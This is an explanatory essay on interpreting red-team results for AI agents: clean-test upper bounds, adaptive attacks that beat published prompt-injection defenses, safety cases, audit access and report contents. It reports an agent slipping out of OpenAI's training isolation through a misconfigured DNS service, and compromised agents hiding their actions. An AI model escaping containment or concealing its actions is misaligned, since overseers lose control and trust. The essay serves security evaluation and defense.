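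The provision also covers comparisons between models, not the comparisons between deployments that the company has to make. The chapter's introduction, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, limits the chapter to developers of models and excludes AI systems. Developers should still consider the software around a model, partly because it can change how well safeguards work. They also have to update a model's safety report if new tools, or a material change in how the model is built into other systems, seriously undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. So even under the code, evidence that a model is safe may not hold after it gets new tools.

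A company could still use a stricter version of the idea for its own agents. It might skip a full test of an agent if a thoroughly tested one has the same model, scaffold, instructions and safeguards, and at least the same tools, permissions and data sources. For example, if the red team has tested an assistant that can read, draft and send email, a version that can only read and draft is probably no easier to exploit. Few pairs among the 200 will meet this standard. The company should include some of the exempt agents in its random sample to check this reasoning.

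## What a test that finds nothing can support

Suppose the company's red team sends the email assistant 1,000 planted emails and none works. The true success rate could still be above zero, since an attack that works once in 10,000 attempts would usually give the same result. But a rate of 10% would almost certainly have produced some successes. The company can therefore calculate a plausible upper limit on the rate.

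### The highest rate a clean result allows

By the formula for repeated attempts, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that each one succeeds. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 attempts, 3/n is a good approximation of p. Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n.

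| Attempts without a success | Upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the company knew before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

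After 1,000 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. However many attempts the testers make, a clean test can't rule out that an attacker who makes the same number would very probably succeed.

Clean results are more useful against attackers who get fewer tries. After n failed attempts by the red team, the highest plausible chance of success for an attacker with k attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). With 1,000 failures, that is 26% for an attacker with 100 attempts and 3% for one with ten. To lower that chance to 5%, the team needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, all of them failures. That means more than 58,000 for a stranger who can send the email assistant 1,000 messages, but about 175 for an employee who can submit three manipulated receipts before someone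 notices.

The bound also depends on what counts as an independent attempt. In the browser tests of Mythos 5, no attack succeeded after Anthropic updated its safeguards. If Anthropic again used 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, and all 1,290 attempts were independent, the bound would be 0.23%. But attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If each scenario counts only once, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

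### Clean results on a sample of agents

The same formula works for a random sample of agents. Suppose the company tests 50 of its 200 agents and finds no flaws. Up to 6% of its agents could still have a flaw that the test would have caught. The exact figure is ten agents, or 5%, because the sample covers a quarter of them. If the test catches only half of the flawed agents it examines, the 6% bound rises to about 12%.

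The result is weaker if the 50 agents were built from five templates, ten from each. The design effect could then reduce the 50 results to the equivalent of nine independent ones, which would raise the bound to 28%. The company can't tell how large this effect is, because when every agent passes, the results can't show whether flaws cluster by template.

### Attackers who adapt

Even these bounds apply only to attempts like the ones the team made. Adaptive attackers violate both assumptions behind the bounds, since their attempts aren't independent and don't come from the team's collection of attacks.

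For example, an attacker might spend 200 attempts working out what the mail filter blocks, and then write an email that gets through half the time. A tester who stopped after those 200 failures would have calculated an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate. The arithmetic would be correct, but the success rate changed because the attacker learned from the failures.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defense. Most of these defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero. According to the paper, developers typically test such defenses with a fixed set of known attacks, or with automated attacks that aren't adapted to the defense.

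Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method for each defense that they thought would work well against it. Usually a program proposed an attack, scored the target's response and used the score to write the next attempt. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defenses failed over 90% of the time. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

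| Defense | How it works | Success of the adaptive program |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate model | Above 90% |
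| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Repeating those attacks thousands of times would have made the estimates more precise, but no better at predicting what an adaptive attacker could do.

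These results don't show how easily a stranger could break the same defenses. The program could try many times for each goal, and when attacking the filters it could see their confidence scores. Someone emailing the assistant could not see those scores. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defenses could withstand a strong attacker. But secrecy alone was weak protection, since the program beat MELON 76% of the time without using knowledge of how MELON worked.

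On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every scenario. So even when an adaptive automated attacker finds nothing, a determined group of people might still succeed.

For adaptive attackers, it makes more sense to count whole campaigns than single attempts. Suppose each red team has two weeks to attack the assistant in any way it likes. If one team fails, the upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed in that time is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Ten failed campaigns lower the bound to 26%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. Few companies will hire 59 red teams for an email assistant. They could run an automated attacker 59 times, but those campaigns would probably all miss the same things.

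### Which security claims can evidence refute?

Testing can refute a claim that a system is secure but never prove it. Herley concludes from this that nothing can refute a claim that a system is insecure. A successful attack would confirm the claim, but if none has happened yet, one could still happen later.

Claims of insecurity can therefore be hard to disprove. Suppose a consultant says the assistant isn't secure without a second mail filter. If the company goes without one and nothing happens, the consultant can reply that nothing has happened yet. Herley argues that this problem applies to every claim that a measure is necessary for security, so organizations keep adding measures and never find evidence for dropping one.

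Comparing outcomes doesn't always show whether a safeguard works. Herley points out that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks. Likewise, the second filter could be useless, or it could protect against a failure that hasn't happened yet.

Herley proposes stating the period or conditions under which a claim should hold. The conditions must be precise, since nobody can check a claim about "a sufficiently motivated attacker". The company might instead claim that no outsider who sends up to 1,000 emails between January and March will make the assistant leak a confidential message. A leak in February would refute this claim, and three months without one would confirm it.

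That only works if the company would notice a leak. Herley assumes that people recognize a bad outcome when it happens, but a compromised agent can hide what it has done, as agents did in the 2026 prompt injection competition.

Three months without an incident might also mean that nobody tried. The company wants to know whether an attacker who did try would fail, and a red team can test that by playing the attacker. Herley's argument therefore doesn't rule out claims about attackers the team can imitate, but it is much harder to answer for attackers with skills or methods that nobody on the team has.

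*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that people revise security claims when they find counterexamples, as scientists do with theories. For example, if an attack through a calendar invitation succeeds, the company could limit its claim to ordinary emails until it fixes the problem. This is a sensible way to handle claims that nobody can prove, as long as someone keeps looking for counterexamples.

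### The case for trusting a limited test

A test that finds nothing can be good evidence without being proof, and companies make most decisions without proof. The best arguments for relying on such a result combine the number of failed attempts with other information.

What a test that finds nothing can support depends partly on how earlier assistants performed. Suppose half of the company's previous assistants were resistant, with attacks working 0.1% of the time, and half were weak, with attacks working 5% of the time. A new assistant withstands 100 attempts. A resistant assistant would do this about 90% of the time and a weak one about 0.6% of the time. The chance that the new assistant is weak therefore falls from 50% to less than 1%. If nine in ten earlier assistants had been weak, the chance would fall from 90% to about 6%.

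This calculation assumes that the new assistant resembles the old ones and that there are only two kinds. A third kind might resist every attack in the team's collection but be easy to break with a different one. It would pass the test as easily as a resistant assistant, so the team couldn't tell the two apart from a clean result. Several of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke were like this.

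An owner can also measure how much work an attack takes. Participants in the 2026 competition needed about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the company blocks senders after 20 suspicious emails, it could stop many more attackers before they succeed with Claude Opus 4.5 than with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Nasr and colleagues would object that a defense isn't secure if someone can break it in a day on a cluster of ordinary computers. That standard is clearly right for a cryptographic system, but it is too strict for some deployments, because someone who wants one false $500 expense claim approved may not go to that trouble. The argument from effort fails if attackers are more skilled than the testers or can reuse each other's work, since someone who copies a reliable published attack may need only one attempt.

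A test that produces no failures can still contain signs of failures to come. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce harmful output, even when a single response would almost always be safe. They then used the riskiest queries to predict the risk of the worst query in a much larger set.

Their method relies on a regular pattern. When the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor. Suppose the team has 1,000 planted emails and measures how often each one works. The best works 1% of the time and the tenth best works 0.1% of the time. The tenth best out of 1,000 is roughly what the team would expect as the best out of 100. From 0.1% to 1%, the natural logarithm goes from −6.9 to −4.6, which is a third closer to zero. If it moves a third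 closer with every tenfold increase, the forecast is:

| Number of emails | Success rate of the best one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

If the team had sent each of its 1,000 emails only once, it would probably have seen no successes and had no warning. The actual method fits a line through the ten highest results instead of two.

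Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the query-set sizes they tried when forecasting the worst query's risk, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A tenfold error is large, but a test with no failures gives an owner no estimate for the worst query.

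In most of these experiments, the researchers predicted the probability of one specific harmful output, which they could calculate directly from the model. Estimating how often a query produces any useful harmful answer requires sampling many responses to it. In a smaller experiment of that kind, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

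The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how real attackers may adapt. Their forecast for 100,000 planted emails would therefore apply to 100,000 more emails from the same red team, written in the same way.

Later methods can measure rarer failures with fewer attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance that a particular query produces harmful output. The researchers sample from a version of the model altered to make harmful outputs more common, then correct for the change by giving less weight to outputs that the original model would rarely produce. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary attempts with no harmful output would only give an upper bound of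 0.6%. But the method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a company that rents its model from a developer usually doesn't have.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating the probability of a rare failure in stages, using only the model's responses. If 10% of prompts cause mild misbehavior, 10% of those cause something worse, and 10% of those cause the failure in question, the failure's overall probability is 0.1%. At each stage the method generates new prompts similar to the worst ones so far, so it doesn't rely on the rare ones turning up by chance.

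Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced extremely long or repetitive answers. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution built with another language model, and the estimates changed a lot when that distribution changed. The researchers therefore warn against reading the estimates as failure rates in actual use. They also point out that ordinary automated red teaming finds severe failures by searching for them, so it can't show how common those failures are.

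If a company runs a large bounty program on the safeguards it actually uses and nobody claims the reward, that result is evidence from many attackers with different methods. It would be stronger evidence than surviving a small test, because participants in both the 2026 competition and Nasr and colleagues' contest broke everything the organizers gave them.

Counting attempts still overstates how much such a program proves. The 2026 competition had about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, or 21,000 per model on average. If one model had withstood that many, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.014% on the success rate per attempt. But 50 people accounted for about 88% of the activity. If each of them counts as one independent campaign, up to about 6% of similar attackers could still succeed.

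Treating an unclaimed reward as evidence of a strong safeguard also assumes that skilled people tried to claim it and would have reported a success. Someone who can steal $100,000 with an attack has little reason to report it for a $5,000 reward. A company that knows only that nobody claimed the money can't tell whether its safeguard is strong or the program attracted few participants.

### Removing the permission an attack needs

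A company can avoid some of these problems by designing its system so that an attack cannot succeed. Suppose its mail server rejects every message from the email assistant to an outside address unless an employee approves it. A planted email may still fool the model, but no wording can make the server skip the approval check.

The company can show that the server enforces the rule by inspecting one piece of software and its settings, but to show that the model will resist planted instructions, it would have to consider every possible email. Ten correct rejections by a server with a simple rule can be fairly strong evidence, while ten failed attacks on the model are weak evidence.

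Herley observes that every formal proof of security starts from assumptions about what an attacker can and can't do. The rule on the mail server likewise assumes that confidential text can leave only by outgoing email. An attacker might instead get the assistant to put the text in a calendar invitation or a shared document, or persuade the employee to approve the message.

The rule also has to work as intended. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's training environment was supposed to keep its models off the internet. On September 20, an agent got around this through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates network names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. Red teams are still useful when a company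 relies on guarantees by design, because they can look for forgotten routes and wrong settings.

The main drawback is that the agent can do less. An email assistant that needs approval for every outside message saves its user less time, and if employees have to approve hundreds of messages a day, they may stop reading them. Partial limits are often a good compromise. The expense agent's $500 limit caps the damage from each wrongful payment, though it doesn't prevent such payments. To cap the total damage, the company also has to limit how many payments the agent can approve.

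A guarantee that limits what an attack can do also makes it easier to accept a weak clean result. An upper bound of 3% on the success rate per attempt may be good enough if the worst a planted email can cause is a bad draft, but even 0.3% may be too high if the email can cause the draft to be sent to anyone.

### Where red team results fit in a safety case

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable for a particular use. Companies in fields such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a long-term goal, because unexpected behavior at each new level of ability makes it hard to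 match the rigor of those fields.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, shows what the evidence might look like. It describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring what it does. Red teaming tests several of these. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has groups of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation, and it uses an automated attacker to check a model's robustness before public release. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short.

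The DNS incident illustrates why the argument shouldn't depend on one layer. The isolation failed, but the monitoring system detected the failure within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the job still took two and a half hours. A safety case that relied on monitoring would therefore need to show that warnings arrive and how quickly staff can act on them. OpenAI now says it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

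The company could write a much smaller safety case for its email assistant. The main claim might be that a stranger who can only send email is unlikely to obtain confidential messages during the next three months. The argument could have four parts:

| Part of the argument | Main evidence | What the red team adds |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely obeys planted instructions | Tests by attackers who adapt | A success rate, or an upper bound if nothing worked |
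| Outside messages need an employee's approval | The mail server's software and settings | Attempts to find a way around the rule |
| The company would notice a leak and stop it | Records of alerts and response times | Staged leaks that staff don't know about in advance |
| The tested assistant is the one in use | A record of all seven parts of the deployment | An exact description of what it attacked |

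A test that finds nothing mainly supports the first part. If the second part is strong, the company can tolerate more doubt about the first, but one persuasive email might fool both the assistant and the employee who approves its messages.

The safety case also gives the red team better targets. The company can ask the team to refute each part of the argument rather than look for any flaw. For example, a staged leak that goes unnoticed for a week would be a serious finding, even if no planted email fooled the assistant.

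### A ladder of claims

Test reports often go from "we found nothing" to "the system is secure" without evidence for the steps in between. The table starts with the claim that needs the least evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These testers did not succeed | A record of the configuration, the attempts and the standard for success, with checks that nobody overlooked a success |
| Attempts of this kind succeed at most 0.3% of the time | At least 1,000 independent attempts from a stated set of attacks and scenarios, all without success |
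| At most 6% of the company's agents would fail this test | A clean random sample of 50 agents, or more if flaws cluster and the sample isn't random |
| An adaptive attacker with two weeks is unlikely to succeed | Many clean campaigns by skilled teams that work differently, know the defenses and have at least two weeks |
| No planted email can cause this particular harm | A limit outside the model, a check of its software and settings, and a search for other routes |
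| The risk is acceptable for this use | A safety case that also covers possible damage, monitoring and response |
| The system is secure | No finite set of tests is enough |

The steps don't always depend on each other. A company can show that its payment system rejects claims above $500 without knowing how often the expense agent obeys planted text. It can also have excellent evidence about 1,000 attempts on one assistant but none about its other agents.

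For most companies, the hardest conclusion to support is that an assistant that resisted a stated set of attacks would also resist an adaptive attacker. More attempts of the same kind add little evidence for this, so the company should spend the next part of its budget on a team with different methods or on removing a permission. If the assistant only needs to write to five suppliers, limiting it to those five addresses will probably improve security more than testing it with another 10,000 attack emails that fail.

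How much an outsider can rely on any of these claims also depends on who checked the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they have enough access to rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. For example, even a flawless report on 1,000 failed attempts against the email assistant is of little use to a customer of the company if the red team was given a copy with stricter filters than the one employees use.

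## Reporting a result and deciding when to retest

Most readers of a red team report took no part in the test, so they can judge where the result applies only from what the testers wrote down. They may be deciding whether to buy the email assistant, approve a similar agent or pay for another test.

### What a report has to state

| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact configuration, with versions and settings | The reader has to see how the tested deployment differs from their own |
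| Which safeguards were on, and what they stopped | An attack that only the filter stopped may work on an agent without that filter |
| Who the testers were and how many hours they spent attacking | Little skill or time could explain a clean result |
| What the testers knew and could see | A stranger may be unable to repeat an attack that relied on inside knowledge |
| Attempts in each scenario, including failures | Without them, nobody can calculate a success rate or an upper bound |
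| The standard for success, and who or what applied it | Two teams can describe the same behavior as a leak and as a harmless draft |
| Which findings the testers shared with each other, and when | The overlap between their lists is useful for estimating missed flaws only if they worked independently |
| What nobody tested, and why | Readers may otherwise assume that the testers looked and found nothing |

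Michel recommends asking about several of these. He also recommends asking whether someone ordered the test to help sell something, whether the owner decided that some findings needed no repair, whether the testers attacked the live system or a copy, and whether it contained real data. The last two questions matter for the email assistant because a copy with 50 tidy messages in its mailbox may behave differently from one with ten years of mail.

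Stating which safeguards were on takes only a sentence or two. In July 2026, Anthropic described incidents involving three of its models in its own cybersecurity tests. It stated that the models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring against misuse but still had their safety training. Readers therefore know that the incidents are weak evidence about the product with its safeguards on, and that Anthropic wasn't using the "helpful-only" versions it sometimes tests.

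### Two summaries of the same test

Suppose a red team has tested the email assistant, and the company publishes this summary:

> Experts thoroughly red-teamed the assistant for two weeks using the latest techniques. They found only two issues, and the company has addressed both. The assistant strongly resisted prompt injection.

The testers could have summarized the same exercise like this:

> Three testers spent 80 hours each attacking the version of the assistant that employees were using on March 2, with its usual instructions, tools and permissions and with the mail filter on. The testers had read the instructions and could see the assistant's actions, but not the filter's scores. They worked separately in the first week and shared their findings in the second. They sent 50 planted emails in each of 20 scenarios. An attempt counted as a success only if the mail server's log showed a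 confidential message going to an outside address. Twelve of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, six in each of two scenarios. The testers then chose ten emails from each scenario at random and sent them again with the filter off. Of these 200 attempts, 38 succeeded, in nine scenarios. Most of the 38 emails cited an approval that nobody had given. The company has since added a filter rule that blocks the wording of the 12 successful emails, but nobody has tested it. The testers did not try attachments, calendar invitations or attacks from an employee's account.

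Nothing in the first summary is plainly false, but readers can't tell from it how vulnerable the two scenarios were. Attacks in those scenarios worked 12% of the time, so an attacker who knew about either one would have had about a 72% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

The difference is even greater for someone responsible for the expense agent. It uses the same model, so they might conclude from the first summary that it also resists prompt injection. But the expense agent has no mail filter, and planted emails worked on the assistant in nearly half the scenarios when its filter was off. That result doesn't establish a success rate for the expense agent, whose tools and task are different, but it is a good reason to test the agent soon, starting with invented approvals.

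The second summary also shows where there is no evidence. Employees send receipts to the expense agent as files, and nobody tested attachments. The company's fix doesn't protect the expense agent either, because it blocks certain wording in incoming mail, which that agent doesn't read.

### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

When a report leaves out details like these, even the people involved may disagree about what the test showed. On October 26, 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through third-party software for sales, HR and IT, not through Anthropic's model Claude. Cathedral's draft report lists salary information, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages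 about Anthropic's advanced models among the data the agents reached.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems. A spokesperson said that Anthropic's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic says the agents never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. It accuses Cathedral of overstating what the findings mean for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible.

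Both sides agree on the main finding that outsiders could get into some of Anthropic's business systems, and one successful intrusion is enough to prove it.

The 12 hours are harder to interpret because they may cover only the successful part of the attack. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up. If the claim is true, a reader who wants to know how hard the intrusion was needs to count those days too. The failed attempt would also be evidence that Anthropic's own software resisted attack, but weak evidence unless Cathedral says what it tried.

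The agents didn't reach the model weights, but they may not have tried, so the intrusion can't show whether they could have. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* tells outside researchers to exploit a flaw no further than necessary to prove that it exists, and to avoid accessing data. These rules protect employees and customers, but they also prevent a tester from finding out what else an attacker could reach through the flaw. Cathedral would need evidence of a route from the sales and HR systems to something more sensitive to support a claim about national security. Anthropic can't rule out such a route just because Cathedral didn't take one.

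The same policy excludes systems that another company owns, operates or controls, so Cathedral's route may have been outside its scope. However, the policy dates from February 2025, and different rules may have applied to this test. A real attacker would ignore those limits, so a company that wants to know whether outsiders can read its internal messages has to get its suppliers' permission to test their software too.

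The intrusion also provides no evidence of how well Claude resists prompt injection, because the agents didn't attack Claude. Chowdhary suggests that every company that buys business software now has the same exposure. Other companies probably do have flaws of this type, but they can't check for these specific ones because neither side has named the suppliers or the flaws.

An unnamed Trump administration official told the *Washington Post* that if a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. That worry is reasonable for the systems Cathedral entered. Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws, but its monitoring flagged only some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, so it might have missed other intruders.

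Michel's question about selling something applies to both companies. Cathedral sells security services, and Anthropic went public less than a month later. Having something to sell doesn't make a company's claims false, but a full record of hours, failed attempts, permissions and systems reached would let readers rely less on either company's word.

### When an old result stops applying

Even a complete report describes a deployment that may soon change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when an important condition is no longer met. For the email assistant, these conditions are mostly the parts of the deployment that the testers recorded.

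| Change | Why the old result is weaker | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The model may obey planted text more or less often, and different scenarios may now be the weakest | New attacks in every scenario, as well as the old successful ones |
| New tool | A fooled agent can do something new, and the connecting software may have flaws | Attacks that aim at the new tool, alone and combined with old ones, and a penetration test of the connection |
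| Wider permissions | The same attack can do more damage | Attacks that fooled the model but failed for lack of permission |
| New data source | More people may be able to send the agent text | Planted text sent through the new source |
| Changed safeguard | Attacks that the old safeguard stopped may now work | Attacks it blocked, and new ones adapted to the replacement |

Model updates can change results a lot. Attack success rates fell by more than half between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. A new safeguard can change results as much as a new model, as it did in Anthropic's browser tests of Mythos 5.

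These examples all show improvement, but only on average. A new version could resist attacks better overall and still be worse at the one task a company uses it for. Some developers also update a model without changing the name customers rent it under. The company should ask for a fixed version if it can, and otherwise record the version with every test.

A new tool can create security flaws that don't depend on fooling the model. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. In controlled experiments, the firm's researchers bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. A red team that only sends planted emails would miss such flaws.

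The article's headline overstates the finding. Anthropic introduced the protocol, but the flaws are in software built around it, and the researchers didn't report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. A company that uses the protocol should find out whether its connecting software is affected instead of assuming all such software is equally unsafe.

Changes to a deployment usually weaken a clean result more than they weaken a finding. If a planted email could make the assistant leak a message last month, adding a calendar tool since then is unlikely to have fixed that. But if 1,000 attempts failed last month, they are not evidence about attacks that use the calendar, because the assistant didn't have it yet.

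The company can't repeat 240 hours of testing after every update, but it can run a smaller test to check whether attacks have become more successful. In the invented test, 1.2% of attempts succeeded with the filter on. Suppose the team writes ten new emails for each of the 20 scenarios after an update, and treats six or more successes as a warning. If the success rate is still 1.2% and attempts are independent, the test will give a false warning about 3% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5%, it will give a warning about 94% of the time. The test will often miss smaller increases and new kinds of attack that the scenarios don't cover.

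Results also become outdated when the deployment stays the same, because attackers find new methods. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend regular in-depth assessments, extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly. The payment card standard requires penetration tests at least once a year and after any significant change. A yearly test is probably too infrequent for an agent whose model changes every few months, so retesting after significant changes matters more for AI agents.

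### Replaying old attacks

After a repair, the natural first step is to resend the successful attacks. In the invented test, the company added a filter rule against the wording of 12 emails. If all 12 now fail, the rule works as intended. But the assistant itself is as easy to fool as before, and an attacker may get past the rule by rewording one of the emails.

Replaying an attack once proves even less if the repair affects the model's behavior. Suppose the company rewrites the assistant's instructions instead of adding a rule. An email that used to work 12% of the time will fail on a single replay 88% of the time, even if the new instructions do nothing. It takes 24 replays to bring the chance that they all fail under useless instructions below 5%.

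Retesting only the attacks that succeeded before can also make a new model look more resistant than it is. Only about half of the successful attacks from the 2025 competition worked again on the same model. So if the company switches models and six of its 12 old emails still work, it can't conclude that the new model is twice as resistant, because only about six might have worked again on the old one. The team should compare the models by replaying the emails on both.

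The team can learn more from old attacks if it withholds some of them from the people making the repair. It could give them half of the successful emails and test the repair with the other half. If only the emails they have seen stop working, the repair probably recognizes those particular texts. If the withheld emails stop working too, the repair may have dealt with the tactic behind them.

Even then, the collection contains only emails the team has already thought of. A replay can't reveal a weakness in calendar invitations if nobody has planted text in one. To find new flaws, the company has to give testers time to invent attacks and tell them about the repair so they can look for ways around it. Old attacks remain useful as an automatic check after each update, since a later change can undo a repair without anyone noticing.

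### Access for outside testers and reasons for secrecy

Outside testers may be unable to write a complete report because the developer controls what they see. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. Readers can rarely tell from this information exactly how a test worked, whether its conclusions generalize, or whether someone softened or withheld bad results. When developers give deeper access, they usually do so through private contracts, and they can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

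Brundage and colleagues want auditors of leading AI developers to have secure access to non-public information, including model internals, records of decisions and interviews with staff. How much access they need depends on what they audit and how much confidence the audit is meant to provide. Auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and should disclose their financial relationships. The company could correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions. The report would follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

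Much of this proposal goes beyond current practice. A firm that tests one email assistant needs a contract that lets it choose the standard for success and report what it wasn't allowed to test. Without one, its client could remove the most useful parts of the report. The firm doesn't need information about how the model was trained.

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Test records can contain trade secrets and customers' data, and a description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. In its policy, Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written notice before disclosing a flaw, so that disclosure doesn't harm its services or customers. Companies in Glasswing, an Anthropic program for finding software flaws, asked for confidentiality because they feared sharing their findings would make them targets, according to an Anthropic spokesperson.

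Partial publication can address many of these concerns. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while outsiders get a redacted version. For especially sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read it at the company's offices under a nondisclosure agreement. These arrangements take staff time, and the stricter kinds of audit they describe still need research to make them affordable.

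Secrecy can also have a time limit. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that the company was shortening its disclosure window for software flaws from 90 days to 30 for high and critical severity, and to 45 for the rest. A deadline like this pressures whoever must fix the flaw, but it suits ordinary software better than language models, because a programmer can often remove a software flaw completely, while a model's tendency to obey planted text may remain after several updates.

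For such a weakness, the company could publish the attack's type and success rate but not its text. It has much less reason to keep the rest of the report secret. An attacker gains little from learning that three people spent 80 hours each on the email assistant, made 50 attempts in each scenario and never tried attachments. The last detail is the most sensitive because it shows attackers where to look, so the company may want to test attachments before publishing.
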